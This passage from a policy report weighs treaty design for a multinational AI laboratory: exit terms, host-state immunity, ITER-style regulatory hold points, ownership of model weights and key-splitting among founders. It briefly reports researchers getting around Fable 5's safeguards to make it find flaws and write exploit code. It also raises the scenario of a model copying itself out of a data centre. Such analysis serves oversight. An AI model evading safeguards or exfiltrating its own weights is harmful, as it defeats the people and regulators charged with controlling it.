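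The EU was willing to negotiate British use of the encrypted signal, but not a British role in designing it or access to its security details. Theresa May's government replied that it could not let British forces depend on a system it could not check, and withdrew from the secure part of Galileo at the end of 2018. Britain had already set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, estimated to cost £3–5 billion. It dropped the plan in September 2020, and its military continued to rely on American GPS.

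Britain broke no rules and left in an orderly way after a long notice period, but this did not protect its access. Replacing the system would have cost roughly three to four times what it had paid in. An ally that joined an AI consortium through the EU, as the members of the new European lab have done, would face the same problem if it left the EU. Its negotiators would do best to settle at the start how former members will be treated, before any government knows whether it will become one.

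### Russia at CERN and on ExoMars

Russia was never a member of CERN. It took part through a cooperation agreement and had observer status in the Council. The members suspended that status in March 2022, within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and barred new projects with Russian institutes. Ending the existing cooperation took much longer. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

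Some scientists argued that CERN had kept contacts open through the Cold War and that Russian physicists had not started the war in Ukraine. Ukraine, an associate member, wanted a complete break, but the Council kept CERN's separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an intergovernmental organisation with several member states, but Russia pays most of its budget. Russian researchers could therefore still take part in CERN's experiments through the institute.

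CERN could wait because it publishes its results anyway. A consortium could not take two years to withdraw access to a frontier model from a partner at war with a friendly state. The break with Russia also did not undo past exchanges. Russian plants had made most of the crystals in one of CERN's two largest detectors. The crystals stayed in place, and Russian physicists kept the experience they had gained.

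ESA's ExoMars mission to put a European rover on Mars could not fly without Russian parts. Russia became the main partner after NASA pulled out in 2012, and was to provide the rocket, the landing platform and the small radioactive heaters that keep the rover warm at night. The launch was due in September 2022. ESA suspended the cooperation that March and ended it in July, leaving the finished rover in storage.

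In April 2024 ESA signed a €522 million contract with Thales Alenia Space to complete the mission, including a new European lander. NASA agreed to supply the launch, heaters and parts of the landing engines, so ESA replaced its dependence on one partner with greater dependence on another. ESA now plans to launch in late 2028, six years late, and land in 2030. The White House proposed cancelling the American contribution in its 2026 budget, but NASA later confirmed that it would still contribute.

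A rule requiring notice would not have saved the 2022 launch, because nobody could build a lander in a year. A second source for each essential part would have helped, but it costs money that partners usually hope to save by cooperating. For an AI consortium, the essential parts include chips, a large enough data centre and the engineers who know the training software.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

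Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation.

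At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence, until further notice, to export the models to any country or release them to any "foreign person" anywhere. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

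The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. The department often sends such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular buyers in China, but it had never used one against every foreigner in the world, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

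The government imposed the worldwide ban after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including competitors', could do the same, but the company ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Even so, a worldwide ban was too broad a response to a fear about a few hostile states. The allies were not its target, and Leicht called their loss "mere collateral damage" of domestic American policy.

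British politicians complained that hospitals and researchers had lost the model. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes one, Al Carns, as saying British hospitals were already piloting it. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it. The same order would have done far more damage a year later, once hospitals had rebuilt their procedures around the model.

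The allies could only lobby, while the negotiations that mattered were between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Downing Street asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The G7 leaders did not discuss the order itself at their meeting in Évian, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI.

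Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to the American organisations named in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A German engineer at a named company in Ohio could therefore use Mythos again, but a German hospital could not. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos.

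In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious flaws and computing power for testing. The stricter filter also applies to foreign users, but Anthropic made none of these promises to their governments.

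Lawyers doubt that the order was valid. Users abroad had remote access to the models but did not have the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control remote access, according to Mayer Brown. The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. An American legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

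The government has not given up the method. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had needed no formal review by other departments, and that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since proposed an American standards body to test models before release. TechCentral points out that the department could still issue the same kind of order alongside such a body.

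Allies inside a consortium would be more exposed than customers in one respect. If the joint laboratory were in the United States, a similar letter could bar the allies' own researchers from the model they were building, because the rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. In June, an exemption for staff came only after two weeks, and a training run could not go that long without half its engineers.

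### What a leaver cannot give back

American agreements on civil nuclear trade give the United States the right to demand the return of material and equipment if a partner breaks certain terms. A consortium's treaty can include the same right for chips, but it would be of little use for model weights, since nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. Departing researchers also remember which methods failed, and that knowledge may save a rival more money than the weights would.

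An exit clause can still stop the supply of later models, oblige the leaver to keep secrets and report incidents, and preserve inspectors' rights after membership ends. ESA's Convention leaves the agency and the departing state to agree on any additional obligations. For an AI consortium, waiting until a member leaves is too late, because by then the leaver has what it wants and little reason to agree. Founders should fix these duties in the treaty and make each member deposit money as security for them.

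**Lock-in periods.** CERN's first members could not leave for seven years, which suits a laboratory that takes years to build. Seven years before Fable 5, OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages for fear of disinformation, as RUSI recalls, and no government could have judged then what a seven-year commitment to AI would involve. Long notice periods also cause problems. Under CERN's rule, a state that gave notice in January could receive new models for almost two more years, while a state that left because it thought a model dangerous would have to keep paying for it. The treaty could instead end access to new weights on the day of notice and charge the leaver only for work the members had already approved. A state might then lose access while still paying, as Britain's firms did under Galileo, but it would have accepted that rule in advance.

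**Forfeited stakes.** Leicht's penalty for early withdrawal, losing one's stake, deters members only up to the value of that stake. A member with $20 billion in the project would probably stay if Washington offered it data centres worth $10 billion, and might well leave for $30 billion. If the project fell behind, its shares could lose most of their value, so the penalty would shrink when members were most tempted to leave. A cash deposit held outside the project would keep its value. Members that leave over safety could get their deposit back if independent testers had found that the consortium broke its own limits, or if the other members had changed those limits against the leaver's vote.

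**Guaranteed access.** A departing member might ask to keep using the current model for a year while it finds a replacement. This is reasonable if it uses the model through the consortium's data centres, because the remaining members can end the service later without having to recover anything. It would be foolish to promise the same to a state expelled for misuse.

Members that have broken no rule need a guarantee more than leavers do. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because a contract cannot force a company to break an export order. A refund would not have helped much either. A customer paying €100 million a year would have received about €4.9 million for 18 lost days, however much damage the interruption had caused.

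A better remedy would be an annex like Lutnick's, written before a crisis. The United States would list the consortium and its members' public bodies as approved recipients, so that a general order would not apply to them unless it named them. The list would prevent an accidental cut-off like the one in June, but it would not stop a secretary from cutting off an ally deliberately.

The guarantee would need an exception for a model that proved dangerous, and that exception would have to apply equally to the host country. If American hospitals got a model back on the fourteenth day, allied hospitals would get it back the same day. The members' testers would also have to see the evidence within days. In June, only Washington and the companies could examine the evidence in full.

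A guarantee of access to only one model would soon lose its value. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before its launch on 1 September, although comparable American bodies did. The article describes a decision by the company, not an export order. An access clause would therefore have to bind the developer as well as the government and cover each new version from the testing stage onwards.

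## Immunity and the law of the host country

The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company and has to obey American law. A host-state agreement, a treaty between an organisation and the government of the country where it is based, can place a joint laboratory partly outside that country's law. The founders of an AI consortium would have to decide how much protection to ask for, because a clause that stops a minister from seizing a model can also keep out a safety inspector.

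### What a host government grants

CERN's agreement with Switzerland shows the usual terms. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), no Swiss official may enter CERN's grounds or buildings without the Director-General's express consent. CERN is immune from lawsuits unless its Council waives the immunity, and no authority may search or confiscate its property, whoever holds it. CERN pays no tax on its buildings, and its foreign staff pay no Swiss tax on their salaries. Switzerland must also make it easy for anyone CERN officially invites, whatever their nationality, to enter and stay in the country. In an agreement published by the Assemblée nationale, France promises to issue any permits ESA's French sites need, free of charge and without delay, which would also be valuable to an AI laboratory waiting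 for a grid connection.

The Swiss agreement also requires CERN's Director-General to lift an employee's immunity if the immunity obstructs justice and lifting it would not harm CERN's interests. CERN must offer people with contract disputes a way to settle them outside the courts. Either side can end the agreement with two years' notice if they fail to agree on changes to it.

CERN needed a further treaty for its work outside its two host states, as CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* explains. The *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organisation for Nuclear* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007) lets victims of accidents with CERN's vehicles sue it, and lets officials assume the Director-General's consent to enter in a fire or similar disaster. An AI treaty would have to state whether officials may also assume consent when a model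 is copying itself out of the data centre.

The protocol also forbids any restriction on the publications and "other information material" that CERN sends or receives for its official work. Its drafters presumably had physics papers in mind, but if an AI treaty repeated the clause, allies could argue that model weights are also information and that the host may not stop their transfer. American negotiators would probably refuse the clause for that reason.

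Free movement of staff would not protect foreign researchers from an order like the one in June, which also covered those already working in the United States. The agreement would have to guarantee foreign researchers both visas and access to technology.

### CERN's own radiation rules

CERN's accelerators produce radiation, so both host states had reason to supervise them. They used to do so under separate agreements with different rules, although the site is technically a single installation, according to a paper for the CERN Council. CERN and the two governments replaced these with one three-way agreement, signed on 15 November 2010. It came into force on 16 September 2011, according to *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN’s facilities* (2011) by ASN, then France's nuclear safety authority.

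Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), CERN writes its own safety rules. The French and Swiss regulators then confirm in writing that the rules protect people as well as national law would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. The three sides meet at least twice a year and agree on dates for inspections, with extra visits if needed. CERN must answer the inspectors' comments and report significant incidents without delay. If the parties still disagree, the dispute can go to a single arbitrator.

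The agreement says a host state may ask CERN to suspend operation, but does not say the state may order CERN to do so. Both governments also keep a general right to protect their own security, and Switzerland must consult CERN as quickly as circumstances allow when it uses that right. A government that feared an immediate disaster could presumably still cut the electricity.

This works at CERN partly because the laboratory has little to gain from hiding a radiation problem and its own staff are the people most exposed. An AI laboratory racing competitors would have more reason to write lenient rules, and its models could harm people far from the site.

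### ITER and the French regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Its buildings and archives are inviolable, according to Legal News' *Présentation en Conseil des ministres de l'accord relatif aux siège, privilèges* (2008). But its founders agreed in Article 14 of the ITER Agreement that the organisation must observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, health, the environment and protection from malicious acts (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006). Under Article 12, immunity does not reduce this duty. In other matters ITER makes its own rules.

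Under ITER's headquarters agreement with France, French authorities and ITER's Director-General agree on a programme of planned and unannounced inspections. The text published by the French Senate allows five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, not counting those prompted by an anomaly. ASN reported five inspections in 2024 and ASNR reported five in 2025, the bottom of that range.

France authorised the ITER reactor in 2012. The next year the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set "hold points", stages at which ITER must stop until it has approval. One of them comes before ITER welds together the first two of the nine steel sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the fusion fuel. ITER considers that weld irreversible. On 1 February 2021 ITER asked for permission to start assembly, and on 25 January 2022 ASN replied that it could not lift the hold point (ASN, 2022).

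The regulator had three main concerns, according to ITER's head of safety (Perrier, 2022, *Tokamak assembly hold point*). The edges of the first two sections did not match the design, so ITER had to show that its welding robots could still join them. It also had to show that the concrete slab under the building would carry the reactor's actual weight in extreme conditions, and that radiation would stay at safe levels without extra shielding. According to Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear*, the sections had been damaged on the way from South Korea.

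The regulator declined to lift a stop that had been among ITER's conditions since 2013, and other work continued. Physics Today inaccurately called this an order to halt assembly. ITER lowered the first section into the pit in May 2022. Later that year it announced corrosion in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which sit next to the vessel. According to ITER Organization's *Machine assembly*, ITER itself suspended assembly and decided to remove the section. The regulator therefore cannot have caused most of the delay.

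ITER resumed installing sections in April 2025 and had six of the nine in place by 28 July 2026, according to ITER Organization (2026). It still needs approval from the regulator, ASNR, to weld them. ASNR expected the new application in 2026.

ITER already knew about the mismatched edges, but ASN criticised a lack of safety culture in how it had handled such defects. The hold point stopped ITER from making the weld while it was still arguing that the problem was manageable. A similar rule would be useful before an AI laboratory releases model weights, which, like the weld, is irreversible.

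The regulator adapted to a new technology. In 2024 ITER said it could not prove the reactor safe for its whole life in advance, because it needed data from each phase of operation to plan the next. ASN accepted a safety case in stages, but warned that ITER might build something and later be unable to prove it safe. AI developers have a similar problem, since they often discover what a model can do only after training it. In 2026 the regulator also exempted the vacuum vessel from pressure rules written for fission reactors but kept its oversight, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*.

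| | CERN | ITER | An ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules | CERN, if both hosts accept them as equivalent | France | The country where it operates |
| How inspectors get in | Visits on agreed dates, plus extra ones if needed | Planned and unannounced visits within an agreed programme | As national law allows |
| How a host can stop work | By asking, or by invoking its own security | By refusing to approve the next stage | By an order under national law |

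Allies should be wary of copying one of ITER's rules. Its Council needs the agreement of the host party, the EU, for decisions on safety matters under Article 14. In a laboratory on American soil, the same rule would let Washington veto any safety decision, including a decision to be stricter.

### Two judgments on immunity

In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether German courts had been right to respect ESA's immunity. Two programmers had worked at ESA's control centre in Darmstadt since the 1970s, but their contracts were with outside firms. When ESA no longer wanted them, they claimed that German law on temporary workers had made them ESA employees. The German courts refused to hear the case.

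In February 1999, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the right to a court in a case brought by workers hired out to ESA. The court said an important factor was whether the workers had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. They could have gone to ESA's independent appeals board or claimed against the firms that had hired them out. The court also warned that states cannot escape their human-rights duties by handing work to an international organisation.

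Immunity does not always depend on an alternative remedy. In 2013 the same court accepted the United Nations' immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although they had no other remedy against it. The 1999 judgment still gives an AI laboratory in Europe a strong reason to set up an independent tribunal. Without one, a tester dismissed for reporting a dangerous model would have a good argument that national courts should hear the case. The tribunal should also be open to contract staff, since researchers on loan from companies would be in much the same position as the two programmers.

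In the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the US Congress gave international organizations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments, which was almost complete at the time. Since 1976, however, people have been able to sue foreign governments in American courts over commercial activity. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, argued that it still had the near-complete immunity of 1945.

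The International Finance Corporation lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, and Indian fishermen and farmers sued it over pollution. In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the immunity of international organisations changes along with that of foreign governments. This allowed the plaintiffs to continue their case, but they lost in the lower courts, which held that the suit was mainly about the running of the plant in India, not commercial activity in the United States.

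A joint AI laboratory in Virginia that sold access to businesses would therefore have much less protection than CERN has in Geneva. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's charter can set a different level of immunity. The founders should set a higher level in the treaty, because the president can use an executive order to withdraw immunity that rests only on the 1945 Act.

### Whether AI laws would reach a joint laboratory

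The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A model trained on the public computing allowance proposed for EFAI, the joint European lab, could pass that level in about ten days if each chip performed a million billion calculations a second.

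The EU AI Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research, or systems used only for defence and national security. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A laboratory that trained a powerful model for its own research, or gave the weights only to member governments, could therefore fall outside the Act. EFAI will be run by a company, so it would have no immunity once it put a model on the market.

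The Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI to cooperate with the EU or its members on policing and justice, which suggests that it otherwise covers them. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to withdraw it, and the maximum fine is at least €15 million. But if the laboratory had CERN's immunities, the Commission could not collect the fine or enter the building without consent. It could still act against companies that built products on the model.

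California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, covers those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework or can be fined, by up to $1 million per violation, and a publicly funded laboratory might never reach that revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.

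State laws on frontier models would clearly cover an American company that trained the consortium's models as a contractor. They probably would not cover the consortium itself, because California's law applies to a "person" who trains a model, and American courts often read that word as excluding governments. A treaty with the United States would also override conflicting state law. If the federal government used a treaty to exempt the laboratory, no federal licensing system would take the place of state law, because Congress has not created one for frontier models.

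### Data centres in several countries

Each host country would need its own agreement, and the laboratory would face the problem CERN once had, with different rules applying to one installation. CERN's 2010 remedy, a single set of safety rules that every host's regulator accepts as equivalent, would work here too. The regulators would also need a common shutdown procedure, because the same AI model can run in more than one place.

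Suppose the laboratory has data centres in Finland, Germany and Canada. If a training run used all three at once, any one government could interrupt it. If each site ran a copy of the finished model, Germany could stop only the copy in Germany, and users could switch to the other two. A shutdown order for safety reasons should therefore bind the laboratory at every site. This rule would give each host a veto over the model's use, so the founders might want the order to lapse after two weeks unless a second regulator supports it.

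The laboratory would probably rent some of its space from cloud companies. Its weights on a rented server would still be its property, and the Swiss agreement protects CERN's property whoever holds it. But the cloud company would have no immunity of its own. The Swiss Federal Council's *Agreements with France and CERN on the law applicable to companies active* (2012), a message about contractors, explains that Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the CERN site and French law on the French part. A government could order the cloud company to disconnect the servers without touching the laboratory's property. To prevent that, the founders would have to own their buildings or have a written promise from the host country.

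### An Article 14 for AI

An ITER-style clause would keep immunity for most purposes and remove it for safety. In outline, it could read:

1. The Organisation shall observe the laws of each host state on AI safety, licensing, incident reporting and the protection of model weights. These do not include export controls or immigration law.
2. Its immunities do not reduce this duty. Safety inspectors may enter at any time without the director's consent.
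3. The Organisation shall obtain the regulator's written approval before it trains a model above a set size, uses that model internally, or releases the model or its weights. The regulator shall decide within 30 days. If it does not, the Organisation may not proceed.
4. The regulator may order a shutdown. The Organisation shall obey at once and may then appeal to an arbitrator.
5. The regulator shall share its evidence with the other members' regulators within three days. Its orders shall treat users in the host state and in other member states alike.
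6. The Council may adopt stricter limits than the host's law without the host's consent.

Excluding export controls would be the hardest point to win from the United States. Without the exclusion, the host could issue another order like the one in June and call it safety law. The 30-day limit is necessary because ITER waited 358 days for its answer in 2022. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish three runs of the size that MacAskill's draft treaty would restrict. Regulators could meet the deadline only if they followed the work from the start instead of waiting for a file.

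A regulator could also misuse the clause, for example by delaying approval until the laboratory hired more local staff. The arbitrator should therefore be able to review refusals as well as shutdowns, but either decision should stay in force during the appeal.

The clause would need a regulator like the French nuclear authority, which was independent of ministers and had experience licensing reactors. No likely host has one for AI. The American and British government institutes that test frontier models have no power to license them, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order. The EU's AI Office comes closer to this, but its powers mostly depend on a developer bringing a model to market. It is also part of the Commission, which helped launch EFAI and would be judging its own project.

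The best solution in Europe would be to turn the AI Office into an independent agency that can license training runs. The EU is unlikely to pass such a law before EFAI opens. Until it does, EFAI's founders could write the hold points into the company's articles and ask national testing institutes from at least two member states to approve each stage.

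## Who owns the model weights and who may use them

After a regulator approves a joint model, the members must still decide who may use it. A clause giving the consortium "ownership of the model" would settle only part of this, because ownership, possession, use and further training are separate rights that the founders can give to different parties.

The owner of the weights may license them, sell them and sue people who misuse them. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates, so developers rely mostly on contracts and trade-secret law. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public. If the weights leaked, the owner could sue the thief but would struggle to stop everyone who had downloaded the file.

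A member that holds a copy of the weights can run the model even if a contract forbids it. A member with only the right to run the model gets answers from somebody else's machines. The right to train lets a member build new models from the weights or from the model's answers. This right is the hardest to withhold because every user receives answers that could be used for training.

### Inventions at Intelsat and ESA

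Early Intelsat members had narrower rights than the free access to all inventions, technical data and information that Forethought lists among the benefits of membership. Under the agreements, in the text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1966), contractors had to disclose the inventions and data that arose directly from their Intelsat work. Members and firms on their territory could use these without royalties, but only for equipment in Intelsat's own satellite system, excluding rockets. If a contractor had built its older inventions into the work, members could use those on fair and reasonable terms, and only as far as necessary. A German firm could therefore use the data without royalties to make parts for the next Intelsat satellite, but not for Symphonie, the Franco-German satellite.

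Contractors kept ownership of their inventions, but the permanent rules of 1973 extended free use of them to ground stations that worked with Intelsat and allowed other uses on fair terms.

Until 1973, Intelsat's members jointly owned its satellites in undivided shares that matched their quotas. Comsat started with 61% of every satellite, a share that shrank as new members joined, but it could not take any satellite for itself. If consortium members owned a model in the same way, a member with a 6% share would have a claim to 6% of its value but no right to a copy of the weights.

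ESA also leaves ownership with the contractor, on the grounds that whoever created a technology is best placed to exploit it. ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014) give others access on the following terms when ESA has paid the full cost:

| Use | Who has access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| ESA's own space projects | ESA, participating states and their firms | Free |
| A participating state's public needs in space | That state and its firms | Reduced price |
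| Scientific research | All member states and their research institutes | Free, but the contractor may refuse to protect its commercial interests |
| Anything else | Participating states and their firms | Market price, with the same right of refusal |

If an AI consortium copied these terms, a German ministry would have to pay, at a reduced price, to use a model that German taxpayers had funded. A German company might get no access, because the laboratory could refuse any use that hurt its commercial interests, and many uses of a general model compete with its maker. In a dispute over what counts as a commercial interest, the parties may ask ESA for a reasoned opinion, but the rules do not make it binding.

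ESA's *Intellectual property rights* describes earlier contract conditions under which member states could get a free licence for their own space requirements. The present rules are less favourable to members but still fairly generous on research. Under similar rules in an AI consortium, a state that declined to pay for a model could ask for free research access. If that access included the weights, copies could end up in universities across the consortium. An AI treaty should therefore offer researchers access through the consortium's machines.

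ESA makes an exception for operational software, the programs it needs to run its missions. When it invites bids, it may ask to own this software, and the contractor then gets a free licence that cannot be transferred. Model weights are more like operational software than a satellite part, so the founders of an AI consortium could make this exception their normal rule. They should be more careful with ESA's rule on unused inventions. If a contractor protects an invention but doesn't exploit it within an agreed period, ESA can look for another firm to do so, and the contractor must license it on favourable terms. Without an exception for safety, a laboratory that held back a model as too dangerous might have to license it to a less cautious competitor.

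### Sealed centrifuges and fighter software

Intelsat and ESA wanted technology to spread among their members' firms, but Urenco's founders wanted to sell what their technology produced and keep the technology itself secret. The British, Dutch and German governments agreed on the project in the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, and the company was formed in 1971. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the uranium-235 that reactors need. The same machines can make material for nuclear weapons, so by the usual account a joint committee of the three governments must agree unanimously before the technology goes to anyone else.

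According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole the centrifuge technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The best known, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and took designs home to Pakistan. Even if an AI consortium required every government's consent to transfer model weights, a supplier's employee could steal them in the same way.

Urenco now has a plant in each founding country and a fourth in New Mexico, which provides about a quarter of its capacity. The three governments signed a separate agreement with Washington in July 1992 to allow the New Mexico plant, and Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994) records the German parliament's approval more than two years later. A separate company, Enrichment Technology Company, now handles the research. Tractatenblad (2011), the Dutch treaty series, describes it as a joint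 venture under British law. The American plant is usually said to receive its centrifuges as "black boxes", which its operators run without access to the design.

The United States supplies the F-35 fighter, and eight partner countries helped pay for its development. Britain contributed about $2 billion, and in 2006 it threatened to pull out unless it could operate and maintain its aircraft independently. The Pentagon still said in 2009 that no partner would get the full source code. Partners need regularly updated data on the radars and missiles their pilots may face, and they prepare much of it in laboratories in the United States, including one in Florida that Britain and Australia share. Israel, a customer rather than a partner, negotiated the right to add some of its own systems, so paying for development did not alone decide who got the most freedom.

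An F-35 partner has its aircraft and could fly them for some time without American help. An ally with a sealed copy of an AI model could likewise keep using it for a while, but could not repair faults or build a successor. Allies that want independence should therefore ask for training rights as well as copies.

### Three possible owners

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the international project would own all the intellectual property, including the models, which would keep the weights from passing to a contractor's creditors or new owner. Transferring those rights to a private company would be a major decision requiring two thirds of the votes. However, under one reading of the voting rules, the United States by itself could transfer them to an American company. The founders could prevent that by requiring unanimity for any transfer of ownership.

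If the contracted laboratory owned the weights, the members would probably pay less, because the laboratory could recover some of its costs from other customers. But the members would need protection in case the laboratory was sold. ESA's *Fully Funded Contracts (Part II A)* has a useful clause that requires a contractor to give four weeks' notice before it transfers its rights and to bind the new owner to the same access terms. The clause would not protect the members against an export order.

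The members could also each own a full copy. This would best protect them from being cut off from the model, but it would leave the weights most exposed to theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop states from stealing weights without government help. Thieves would need to steal only one member's copy to get the whole model. If nine members each kept a copy, and each copy had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

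A consortium that includes the United States would probably do best to own the weights itself, keep sealed copies in at least two countries, and give every member a written right to run the model. The members could license training rights case by case.

### The laboratory's earlier models

A contractor would usually build on its own earlier work. It might continue training one of its existing models, use an earlier model to write training material, or bring software and methods it had already developed. Lawyers call the rights to this earlier work background rights, to distinguish them from the rights to what the contract produces.

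Under ESA's rules, a contractor's background rights stay unchanged. ESA may use them free of charge for the project named in the contract. If ESA needs them for another project, the contractor grants a licence at market price, but may refuse if granting it would harm its commercial interests.

The rule works for a satellite because engineers can usually tell which valve the company brought to the project and can design a replacement if necessary. But further training changes a model's original weights, and nobody can remove the original developer's contribution afterwards. If the consortium trained its first model from a company's existing one, the company could claim background rights in the result and in every later model built from it. It could then refuse to let the consortium hire a competitor to build the next model.

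The consortium could avoid much of this by training from scratch, but it would pay to repeat work the laboratory had already done and would still depend on the laboratory's methods. A permanent licence would be cheaper. Under it, the consortium could use the laboratory's background rights in the joint model and all its successors, whoever built them, for a price agreed before the work began. The laboratory would have little bargaining power then, because the consortium could still choose another company.

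A licence is of limited use if the only people who understand the software leave. Under its right of reproduction, ESA can have another contractor remake something it has paid for, as long as it needs the copy for its own space work. ESA must first offer the job to the original contractor. If someone else gets it, the original contractor must supply documents, technical help and know-how at ESA's expense. An AI consortium could ask for the same right, and have the laboratory deposit its training software and records with a third party from the start. The consortium's engineers should then repeat a small training run from those records every year, because otherwise nobody would discover a missing file until the laboratory had gone.

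### Nine keys, six needed

Under Forethought's plan, any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights. The file would first be encrypted with an ordinary key, which is a very long random number, and the founders would then split that number.

In a smaller example of the split, the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore its value at x = 0, which is 7. A person with one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can have any value at x = 0. For a six-of-nine split, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

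Of the 84 possible groups of six founders that could unlock the weights, 28 exclude the United States. If the United States insisted that the weights never be unlocked without it, the founders could encrypt them twice. The United States would hold one key, and the eight allies would split the other so that any five of them could use it together.

If the key is simply split, one machine has to put it back together, and whoever controls that machine could keep the key. With threshold encryption, each founder instead uses its part separately and sends in only the result, and six results together unlock the file. The parts stay secret, so the founders can use them again for the next model. When a member leaves, the others can calculate new parts and destroy the old ones. The departing member's part is then useless unless at least five others have secretly kept their old parts.

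The scheme makes theft much harder. If thieves had a 2% chance a year of getting each part, independently of the others, their chance of getting six in a year would be about one in 200 million. In practice, the chance would be higher if founders bought the same security equipment, because they would share its flaws. But if four founders lost or destroyed their parts, nobody could unlock the stored weights again.

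### Running the model in another country

Splitting the decryption key among the founders protects the stored weights, but the weights must be decrypted to run the model, because the chips multiply each user's input by them. After one lawful decryption, the state hosting the machines could send in officials to copy the weights from memory, and would no longer need the other founders' parts of the key. Methods exist for computing with encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

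Secure hardware can partly protect the weights. Recent AI chips, including Nvidia's, have a mode called confidential computing. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and when the machine starts, the hardware signs a report on the software it is running. The founders release their parts of the key that decrypts the weights only if the report matches the software they approved. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the data centre's staff cannot normally read.

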